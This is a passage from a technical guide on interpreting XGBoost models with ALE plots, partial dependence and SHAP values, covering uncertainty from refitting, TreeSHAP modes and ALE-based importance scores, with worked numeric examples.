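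Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, make the same distinction for PD. They also warn that the variance between models refitted on resampled data is too low, because the training sets share observations and the models are therefore more alike than models from separate samples. To estimate the variance of the average over m random splits into n₁ training and n₂ test rows, a common correction multiplies the variance between refits by 1/m + n₂/n₁ instead of 1/m. For 15 splits of 80% and 20%, this makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large.

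*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) computes confidence intervals for this average over refits, using the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of refits. Such an interval measures uncertainty about the average, which is different from the spread of the curves. Suppose 20 independent refits have a standard deviation of 0.2 at some point. The 95% interval for their average is about ±0.09, and with 100 refits it would be about ±0.04. In both cases, most individual curves would lie within about 0.4 of the average at that point, and someone who uses a single model has only one of those curves.

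### Testing a curve against random predictors

A curve is rarely exactly flat, even for a predictor unrelated to the outcome. Okoli therefore compares each curve with the curves of random predictors. The ALER band (ALE range band) is a horizontal strip around the median outcome that contains the entire ALE curve for 95% of these random predictors. A point on a real predictor's curve counts as meaningful only if its bootstrap interval lies completely above or below the strip.

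Two statistics summarise the whole curve. The ALE range (ALER) consists of its lowest and highest values, measured from the centre. The ALE deviation (ALED) is the average distance from the centre, weighted by the number of observations in each interval:

ALED = Σ_k n_k · |ALE(z_k)| / Σ_k n_k

Their p-values show how unusual such values would be for a random predictor. For the average socioeconomic status of a school's students, the ALED was 1.06 points (p < 0.001), compared with a median school score of 12.9.

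The test checks the curve's height and does not measure its slope. A centred curve must pass through the middle of the plot, so it will usually overlap the strip there even if it is steep. In the school data, the curve for socioeconomic status overlapped the strip over a stretch containing 127 of the 160 schools, but rose from 11.3 to 14.3 along that stretch. The overlap therefore does not mean that socioeconomic status makes no difference to those schools' predictions. The other 33 schools, including ten at the lowest end, were in stretches where the curve did not overlap the strip.

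The p-values should also be read with caution. Okoli added a column of random numbers to the school data. The column's bootstrap intervals overlapped the strip everywhere, as expected for a variable with no effect, but its ALED was 0.36, with a p-value also below 0.001. One possible reason is that refitting to resampled data makes each curve more uneven, and the ALED counts this unevenness as an effect. Okoli chose the random seed because it gave interesting results, so this case does not show how often such errors occur.

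Resampling individual rows also assumes that they are independent, which fails if several flats belong to the same building. The random predictors are unrelated to everything else, but a useless real predictor may be correlated with a useful one, and a boosted model can then attribute part of the useful predictor's effect to it. With a 5% threshold, about one in 20 useless predictors will appear to have an effect. The ale package can approximate the p-values with a faster method, but according to the manual, Okoli does not consider these approximations acceptable for publication.

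### Cross-fitted curves

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (November 2026) combined held-out data and refitting in one curve. Its random forests used 46 predictors, such as word count and the share of nouns, to predict a geometric property of a language model's internal representation of a short text. The method also works with XGBoost, as in the following pseudocode.

```
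z = interval ends of predictor j, from all rows
divide the rows into 5 folds
for each fold:
    model = XGBoost trained on the other 4 folds
    for each row i in the fold, with i in interval k:
        d[i] = local effect of predictor j for row i under this model
for each interval k:
    step[k] = mean of d over all rows in k, from every fold
add up the steps and centre the curve
```

This recipe differs from the cross-validation in Heiß and colleagues' simulation mainly by combining the local effects from all folds before averaging them. With 1,250 observations and 100 intervals, each fold has only 2.5 observations per interval, so a curve from a single fold would have empty intervals. The combined folds have 12.5 per interval. Combining the effects first should therefore avoid most of the bias from empty intervals, although nobody has compared the two versions in these simulations.

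In the study, a curve's direction counted as stable if a bootstrap interval for the difference between its 10th- and 90th-percentile values excluded zero and the difference had the same sign in at least four of the five folds. By this rule, longer texts had higher predicted values in the early layers of all three language models. In the middle layers of all three, texts with a higher share of common nouns had lower predicted values.

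The sign rule is weak by itself. Five coin tosses give at least four heads or at least four tails 37.5% of the time. The folds' models also agree more often than independent models would, because any two share three quarters of their training rows. The bootstrap interval is the stricter requirement, but if the bootstrap resamples only the local effects, the interval leaves out most of the variation from retraining. The researchers also tested only the five most important predictors for each layer and model, so the list of stable directions does not cover all 46 predictors.

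A cross-fitted curve combines five models, each trained on 80% of the data, so it describes the training procedure rather than a particular model. An auditor should use the deployed model instead.

### A protocol for XGBoost

For a deployed model, the analyst can compute the curve from all available rows, including the training rows, provided they represent the population of interest. Bootstrapping those rows 1,000 times without refitting the model then shows how precisely the data determine that model's curve.

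If the question is about the population, the analyst also needs refits. Five refits are enough to notice severe instability, but the standard deviation of five curves has a typical error of about 35%. Thirty refits reduce that error to about 13% and are a reasonable minimum for reporting a spread. A percentile band needs at least 100 refits, and even then each edge depends on only two or three curves.

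Each refit should repeat every step of the original fitting, including tuning and early stopping (halting training when the error on separate rows stops falling). If tuning is too slow to repeat, the analyst should state in the caption that the band excludes the variation it causes. Bootstrapping creates two problems. Copies of the same row can end up in both the training set and the set used to decide when to stop. Each copy also counts towards `min_child_weight`, so a single unusual flat drawn three times may get a leaf it would not otherwise have had. Keeping all copies of a row on the same side of the split avoids the first problem. Drawing subsamples without replacement avoids both, but the analyst then has to correct for their size and overlap.

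The plot should show the curve of the model in use as a thick line, the refitted curves as thin lines, and the number of observations in each interval below. Thin lines contain more information than a shaded band. If half the refitted curves peak at 60 square metres and the other half at 90, a band may look like a broad plateau that none of the models has.

Centring also tends to make the band narrower near the middle and wider towards the ends. To support a statement about a change from 60 to 100 square metres, the analyst should calculate the difference in the curve's height between those two points for every refit and report the interval of the differences. The edges of the band at the two points do not give this interval, because the heights of a curve at different points are correlated.

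| Claim | When to withhold it |
|---|---|
| The prediction rises between two values | The interval for the difference includes zero |
| There is a peak or threshold | It is absent from many refits, or its position varies too much to be useful |
| The effect has a certain size | The size changes substantially with the number of intervals |
| The predictor has no effect | The refits allow effects large enough to matter, or there were too few observations for the trees to split |
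| One of two near-duplicate predictors matters more | The refits divide the credit differently |

The refits can agree with each other and still share an error. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the tuned XGBoost model's PD curve for x₁ had a bias of 0.54 and a standard deviation of only 0.11 with validation rows. Increasing the total from 1,250 to 10,000 observations reduced the standard deviation to 0.06 but the bias only to 0.42, so a band around this curve would have become narrower but still been in the wrong place.

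ALE did much better in the same setting, with a bias and standard deviation of about 0.05 each at 10,000 observations. But ALE curves from different refits can also share an error, such as the flat upper tail that `min_child_weight` can produce. The curves would then be close together there, all showing no gain from additional space for the largest flats. A missing predictor, such as the age of the building, can also distort every refit in the same direction.

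An analyst can use a simulation based on the real data to look for errors caused by the fitting procedure. The analyst keeps the predictor values, which preserves their correlations and gaps, but replaces the outcome with values from a known formula plus noise. The analyst then trains XGBoost on the new outcome in the usual way and compares the model's ALE curve with that of the formula on the same intervals. If floor area has a straight-line effect in the formula but the curves from repeated simulations level off above 150 square metres, a similar plateau in the real plot is not evidence that rents level off. The check cannot detect a missing predictor, because the formula uses only the columns in the data.

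## Comparing the plots with SHAP values

A SHAP value is one predictor's share of the difference between a single prediction and the average prediction, whereas ALE and PD curves summarise a model over many observations. Plotting a predictor's SHAP values for a whole dataset gives a picture much like an effect plot, and involves the same choice of how to average over the other predictors.

### Dividing up one prediction

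The Shapley formula comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues apply it to predictors in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). They introduce the predictors one at a time, record how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and average each predictor's changes over all possible orders.

Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the predictors in the set S have known values. With none known, v(∅) is the average prediction, and with all of them known, v is the prediction itself. Two predictors have two possible orders, so the SHAP value of x₁ is

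φ₁ = ½ · [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The first bracket is the change when x₁ comes first, and the second is the change when it comes after x₂. With d predictors, the formula for predictor j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include j. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before j.

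The SHAP values of an observation add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. A predictor that never changes v gets a value of zero. If a model changes so that a predictor adds at least as much to every set as before, that predictor's SHAP value cannot fall. Lundberg and colleagues note that only the Shapley formula has all three properties. This holds for any v, so the properties do not determine how to fill in the absent predictors.

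There are two main ways to do that. The marginal version draws the absent predictors from their joint distribution in the whole dataset, regardless of the known values. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known values:

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

When S contains a single predictor, the marginal v is that predictor's PD curve and the conditional v is its M plot. SHAP values therefore have the weaknesses of PD curves or M plots, depending on the choice of v.

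A one-room flat of under 50 square metres in the earlier table of 1,000 flats has a rent of 600 euros. The average is 870, so the SHAP values divide a difference of −270 euros between floor area and rooms. If f is the correct additive formula, the marginal version gives −180 to floor area and −90 to rooms, which is each predictor's contribution minus its average contribution. The conditional version gives −142 to floor area and −128 to rooms. Knowing only that the flat is small lowers the expected rent to 620 euros, and knowing only that it has one room lowers it to about 634. Either fact almost implies the other, so the two predictors receive similar shares.

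### What TreeSHAP computes

The general formula has 2^(d−1) terms for each predictor, which is too many to compute for most models. TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of the trees to get the exact result much faster. It has two modes, which differ in how they define v.

The interventional mode computes the marginal version. It replaces the absent predictors with the values from each row of a background dataset in turn and averages the predictions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) proves that the algorithm is correct and adapts the proof to predictors stored as a set of 0/1 columns, such as a flat's district.

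Filom and colleagues (2023) write in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that the mean squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of rows in the background dataset, but the running time rises as rows are added. They cite the software documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows, which is few for sparse data. For example, a random background of 200 rows has about a 37% chance of containing no member of a group that makes up 0.5% of the observations.

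The path-dependent mode needs no background data. At a split on a known predictor, it follows the observation's branch. At a split on an absent predictor, it follows both branches and weights the results by the shares of training observations that went each way. It was originally meant to estimate the conditional version, but the weights reflect little of the information that the known predictors provide about the absent ones. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem, because the method implicitly assumes that each splitting variable is independent of the others.

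The rent example shows how much the choice matters. Its two trees make the same prediction for every flat in the data and differ only for combinations of predictor values that do not occur there. Both predict 600 euros for the small one-room flat.

| SHAP values for the same flat (euros) | Floor area | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, correct additive formula | −180 | −90 |
| Interventional, tree that splits on rooms first | −141 | −129 |
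| Interventional, tree that splits on floor area first | −199.5 | −70.5 |
| Conditional, either tree | −142 | −128 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on rooms first | −88 | −182 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on floor area first | −225 | −45 |

The interventional values differ between the trees because, like PD, they use the predictions in the two empty cells. The path-dependent values differ even more. They give the predictor at the top of the tree credit for the predictor correlated with it. In the tree that splits on floor area first, knowing the floor area puts the flat in the group of small flats, whose average of 620 euros already reflects their few rooms. Knowing only the number of rooms leaves all three size bands with their original weights, which gives 800 euros.

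Path-dependent SHAP values can differ between two trees that compute the same function. Filom and colleagues construct two such trees, one splitting first on x₂ and the other on x₁. For 27% of the observations, the values for x₁ and x₂ are −0.49 and −0.25 in the first tree but −0.29 and −0.45 in the second. The marginal values are −0.40 and −0.35 in both. The two first splits reduce the variance of the outcome by nearly the same amount, so a small change in the training data could determine which tree an analyst gets. Some of these differences may cancel in a boosted model with hundreds of trees, but this is not guaranteed.

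Analysts should therefore report whether they used the path-dependent or the interventional mode. Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent calculation as the default in 2019, but the documentation that Filom and colleagues cite in 2023 lists the interventional one. Omitting the background dataset can also change the mode. In Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Path-Dependent Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a worked XGBoost example, the software prints a message that it is using the path-dependent mode because it received no background data.

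It also helps to check that the SHAP values and the reference value add up to the model's output. According to the text of the Alibi example, they do, but the check printed below it shows a discrepancy of up to 0.50 on the log-odds scale. The software may have caused this by adding the model's starting value of 0.5, a probability, to log-odds. Such an error would shift the reference value but not change how the predictors compare.

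### One point per observation

A SHAP dependence plot shows one point for each observation, with the predictor's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Observations with the same predictor value can have different SHAP values, which spreads the points vertically. With marginal SHAP values, this spread comes from interactions. An ALE curve has only one height at each predictor value, so it cannot show how much individual observations differ.

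In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, an XGBoost model uses 79 predictors from a medical survey of 14,407 people to predict the risk of death over about 20 years. The SHAP values for blood pressure vary widely among people with the same systolic reading of 180. Colouring the points by age shows that this reading raises the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. In a second model, for kidney disease, part of the spread for blood pressure appears to come from differences in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

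The same paper introduces SHAP interaction values, which divide each SHAP value into a main effect and an interaction term for each other predictor. Subtracting the age term from the SHAP values for blood pressure removes that interaction from the plot, and the term can be plotted separately. This is similar to separating an ALE main effect from a second-order surface, but it gives a result for each person.

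Individual points can also reveal rare effects. In the mortality model, many medical tests have little effect on most people's predicted risk but raise it sharply for a few people with extreme results. An ALE curve includes those people only in its outermost intervals, and if the effect depends on another predictor, averaging may hide it. In Alibi's model of the census income data, most people's SHAP values for age rise with age, but the values are large and negative for people over 60 with high capital gains. The Alibi guide calls this pattern "perhaps not intuitive", and an analyst should count the points before trying to explain it.

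The points also show where observations are sparse. For the flats in the city and the distant town, a SHAP dependence plot for distance would be empty between 10 and 50 kilometres, whereas an ALE plot draws a line across the gap. The empty stretch makes the missing data harder to overlook, but it does not make the SHAP values on either side more reliable. In interventional mode, the SHAP value of each city flat depends partly on predictions for that flat at the town's distance, where the training data contain no similar flats. Even a dense part of the dependence plot can therefore contain extrapolation errors.

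### Where the three methods agree

If f is additive, introducing x₁ changes the marginal v by the same amount at every step:

v(S and 1) − v(S) = f₁(x₁) − E[f₁(X₁)]

The Shapley weights add up to 1, so this difference is also the SHAP value. It equals the centred PD curve and, apart from the width of the intervals, the ALE curve. All points in the dependence plot lie on a single line, however strong the correlation. If a boosted model contains only single-split trees, an analyst can use whichever method is most convenient.

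The methods differ when there is an interaction. Take f = x₁x₂ again, with standard normal predictors and correlation ρ. The average prediction is E[X₁X₂] = ρ. Both predictors have a mean of 0, so knowing only one of them gives an expected prediction of 0 in the marginal version. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore

φ₁ = ½ · (0 − ρ) + ½ · (x₁x₂ − 0) = (x₁x₂ − ρ) / 2

and x₂ has the same value. Among observations with a given x₁, the mean of X₂ is ρx₁, so the average SHAP value is

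E[φ₁ | X₁ = x₁] = ½ρ(x₁² − 1)

This is exactly the ALE curve discussed earlier for this function, while the PD curve is flat. At a correlation of 0.9, the SHAP values at x₁ = 2 have a mean of 1.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. The dependence plot shows both the parabola and the spread around it, so readers can see that the parabola does not describe any individual observation.

The match is specific to that function. For f = x₁²x₂, the SHAP value for x₁ is ½x₂(x₁² − 1), which averages ½ρ(x₁³ − x₁) at a given x₁, while the ALE curve is ⅔ρx₁³. At a correlation of 0.9 and x₁ = 2, the average SHAP value is 2.7 and the ALE value is 4.8. When x₁ is between 0 and 1, the average SHAP value is negative, but the ALE curve is positive and rising. A smooth line through a SHAP dependence plot therefore cannot replace an ALE curve, although both depend on which observations occur at each value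 of x₁.

The slope in a SHAP dependence plot can also differ from the effect of changing the predictor. With f = x₁x₂ and x₂ = 2, raising x₁ by one unit adds 2 to the prediction but only 1 to the SHAP value of x₁. The other half is added to the SHAP value of x₂, even though x₂ has not changed, because the SHAP formula divides a two-predictor interaction equally. ALE assigns the whole change to x₁, so its local effects are better than SHAP slopes for measuring how a small change in x₁ affects the prediction.

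### Credit for a predictor the model ignores

The conditional version can give credit to a predictor that does not appear in the model at all. Suppose f = x₁, again with standard normal predictors. If only x₂ is known, the expected prediction is ρx₂, because x₂ carries information about x₁. The two SHAP values are

φ₁ = x₁ − ½ρx₂ and φ₂ = ½ρx₂

Zhu and Apley measure each predictor's overall importance in this example by the mean of its squared SHAP values. The scores are 1 − ¾ρ² for x₁ and ¼ρ² for x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.39 and 0.20, so x₂ appears to be about half as important as x₁, even though the model uses only x₁. Marginal SHAP values give scores of 1 and 0.

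Dependence plots also have to be read differently with conditional SHAP values. At this correlation, the conditional SHAP values of x₁ have a standard deviation of about 0.2 at any given x₁, even though f has no interactions. This vertical spread comes from the correlation, so it would be wrong to read it as an interaction.

Important predictors can also lose credit. Let f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃, with a correlation of −0.9 between x₁ and x₂ and none with x₃. By Zhu and Apley's formula, the mean squared conditional SHAP value is 0.06 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₃, although the coefficient of x₁ is twice as large. In the data, high values of x₁ usually come with low values of x₂, so the two effects mostly cancel, but they would not cancel if someone changed x₁ on its own.

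Filom and colleagues describe marginal SHAP values as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data, and they think the choice depends on the application. The case for marginal values is strongest when people need to know what the model did. In the United States, for example, lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender's model used only x₁, an applicant with x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = −1.2 would get conditional values of +0.04 for x₁ and −0.54 for x₂. A rejection letter based on these values would list x₂ as the main factor, even though it had no influence on the decision.

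Fidelity to the data makes more sense when the goal is to learn which measurements carry information about the outcome. A hospital deciding whether to drop an expensive test would want to know whether a cheaper one predicts the result well, even if the current model ignores the cheaper one. The conditional version also averages only over plausible combinations of values. But it requires estimating the distribution of every set of absent predictors given the known ones, which is difficult with many predictors or little data. Errors in that estimate then replace errors from extrapolation.

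Filom and colleagues mention the compromise of grouping strongly dependent predictors and calculating a value for each group before dividing it among the members. As with the joint ALE curve for near-duplicates, the group's total is often more reliable than its members' individual shares.

Marginal SHAP values are the natural choice for auditing an XGBoost model because they are always zero for predictors that the trees do not use. Their weakness is that they can depend on extrapolation, and the values do not show how much.

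### Importance scores from ALE

In a December 2025 paper, Zhu and Apley propose importance scores intended to avoid both problems. The main-effect score is the variance of a predictor's ALE curve over the data. For an additive model with f₁ = β₁x₁ and a standard normal x₁, this score is β₁², the same as the marginal SHAP score, regardless of the correlation between predictors.

The main-effect score misses interactions, so Zhu and Apley also define a total score. It links each local effect to one in the next interval instead of averaging the local effects in each interval. If every interval holds 50 observations, this produces 50 paths across the range of the predictor. The score is the variance over all the paths together, which equals the main-effect score plus the average variance between paths. Without interactions, all the paths are identical and the two scores are equal.

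The result depends on which local effects are linked. The simplest rule links the smallest effects in every interval, then the second smallest, and so on. But boosted trees and forests contain small random steps, and this rule puts the low ones in one path and the high ones in another, which makes noise look like an interaction. A second rule repeatedly divides the observations by their other predictors, so that each path links similar observations. Zhu and Apley call these connected paths and recommend them for models that are not smooth.

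They tested the scores on 10,000 simulated observations with four predictors between 0 and 1. The correlation was 0.9 between x₂ and x₃, 0.2 between x₁ and x₃, and zero for the other pairs. The outcome was

4x₁ + 3.87x₂² + 2.97 / (1 + e^(5 − 10x₃)) + 13.86(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coefficients give all four terms the same variance, and x₄ has no effect. The main effects of x₁, x₂ and x₃ should therefore be equally important, while the interaction should put the total scores of x₁ and x₂ above that of x₃. The next table shows the scores for the boosted tree model, as square roots so that they are in the units of f. Permutation importance is included for comparison.

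| Predictor | ALE main effect | ALE total, ordered by size | ALE total, connected paths | Marginal SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.176 | 1.786 | 1.652 | 1.301 | 2.293 |
| x₂ | 1.150 | 1.635 | 1.564 | 1.200 | 2.043 |
| x₃ | 1.155 | 1.322 | 1.169 | 1.230 | 1.767 |
| x₄ | 0.023 | 0.139 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.099 |

The ALE scores with connected paths have the expected pattern. The SHAP scores wrongly put x₃ slightly above x₂. The boosting software's own measure, which adds up the error reduction from each predictor's splits, is much further off and gives x₃ 62% of the total.

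Zhu and Apley also fitted a neural network and a random forest. All three models had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97, close to the highest possible value. The ALE scores were similar across the models, but the SHAP scores were not. The network's SHAP scores for the first three predictors were 1.31, 1.34 and 1.13, in the expected order, while the forest's were 1.28, 1.05 and 1.37. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on data with independent predictors, the boosted trees and especially the forest were much less accurate than the network. This supports their explanation that extrapolation distorted the SHAP scores.

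The boosted model's SHAP scores put the predictors in the wrong order, but they are within about 7% of their correct values. The order is wrong partly because the correct values are close together. SHAP splits the interaction of x₁ and x₂ between the two predictors, so even with the true function its scores would be about 1.29 for x₁ and x₂ and 1.15 for x₃. The corresponding ALE totals would be 1.63 and 1.15.

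SHAP's division of interactions among predictors also explains some of the disagreement in the bike-rental example. The working-day indicator ranked second by ALE total but only fourth by SHAP, with a score of 0.240. Both rankings are valid, but the ALE total counts each interaction in full for every predictor involved, so the totals can add up to more than the variance of the predictions.

Zhu is the first author of the paper and Apley invented ALE plots, so independent tests would be useful. They report this simulation for a single typical dataset. The design also suits ALE in one respect, because it leaves out interactions between correlated predictors, which bend ALE curves. The only interaction is between x₁ and x₂, which are independent, and the correlated predictors, x₂ and x₃, do not interact.

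Zhu and Apley's comparison of computing times does not apply to TreeSHAP. The main-effect scores took less than a second per predictor and the connected-path scores about 2 to 3 seconds, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP. But they calculated SHAP values with the iml package, which uses random sampling and by default needs 200 predictions per observation for each predictor. Lundberg and colleagues found TreeSHAP several orders of magnitude faster than sampling methods for models of moderate size. For their kidney data, they estimated that sampling would take almost two days of processor time to reach low error, and over three years for interaction values.

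A rough count of operations gives a fairer comparison. For a model with 12 predictors and trees that each have six levels and 64 leaves, ALE curves for all the predictors take about 144 steps per tree and observation, and PD curves with 50 points take about 3,600. Path-dependent TreeSHAP takes about 2,300 steps and interventional TreeSHAP with 200 background rows about 12,800, based on the formulas in Filom and colleagues. These counts leave out constant factors, so actual times could differ considerably. ALE is probably still the fastest, but all the methods are practical for most boosted tree models.

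### Choosing a method

The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends using global methods for overall trends and local ones for particular cases. For a boosted tree model with correlated predictors, this means starting with the ALE curve, then using a SHAP dependence plot to see how much individual observations vary. If the spread is large, colouring the points by a correlated predictor may show why. If the two plots have different shapes, the cause could be extrapolation or the way each method handles interactions. Second-order ALE can help distinguish between these causes because it measures the interaction close to the data.

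| | ALE | PD | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How does the prediction change, on average, when a predictor changes slightly for observations near that value? | What is the average prediction if every observation has the same value of a predictor? | How much does each predictor contribute to the gap between one prediction and the average? |
| Extrapolation | Small if the intervals are narrow and do not span gaps | Often severe with correlated predictors | Often severe in the marginal version; the conditional version avoids it but needs an estimate of the predictors' distribution |
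| Interactions | Averaged over nearby observations in the main effect; the rest is in second-order plots | Averaged over all observations | Divided among the predictors involved; marginal values show them as vertical spread |
| Cost for trees | Two predictions per observation for each predictor | One prediction per observation for each point on each curve | One TreeSHAP calculation per observation covers all predictors; the interventional mode slows down as the background data grow |
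| Local or global | Global | Global, but built from individual ICE curves | Local; global when plotted or averaged over many observations |
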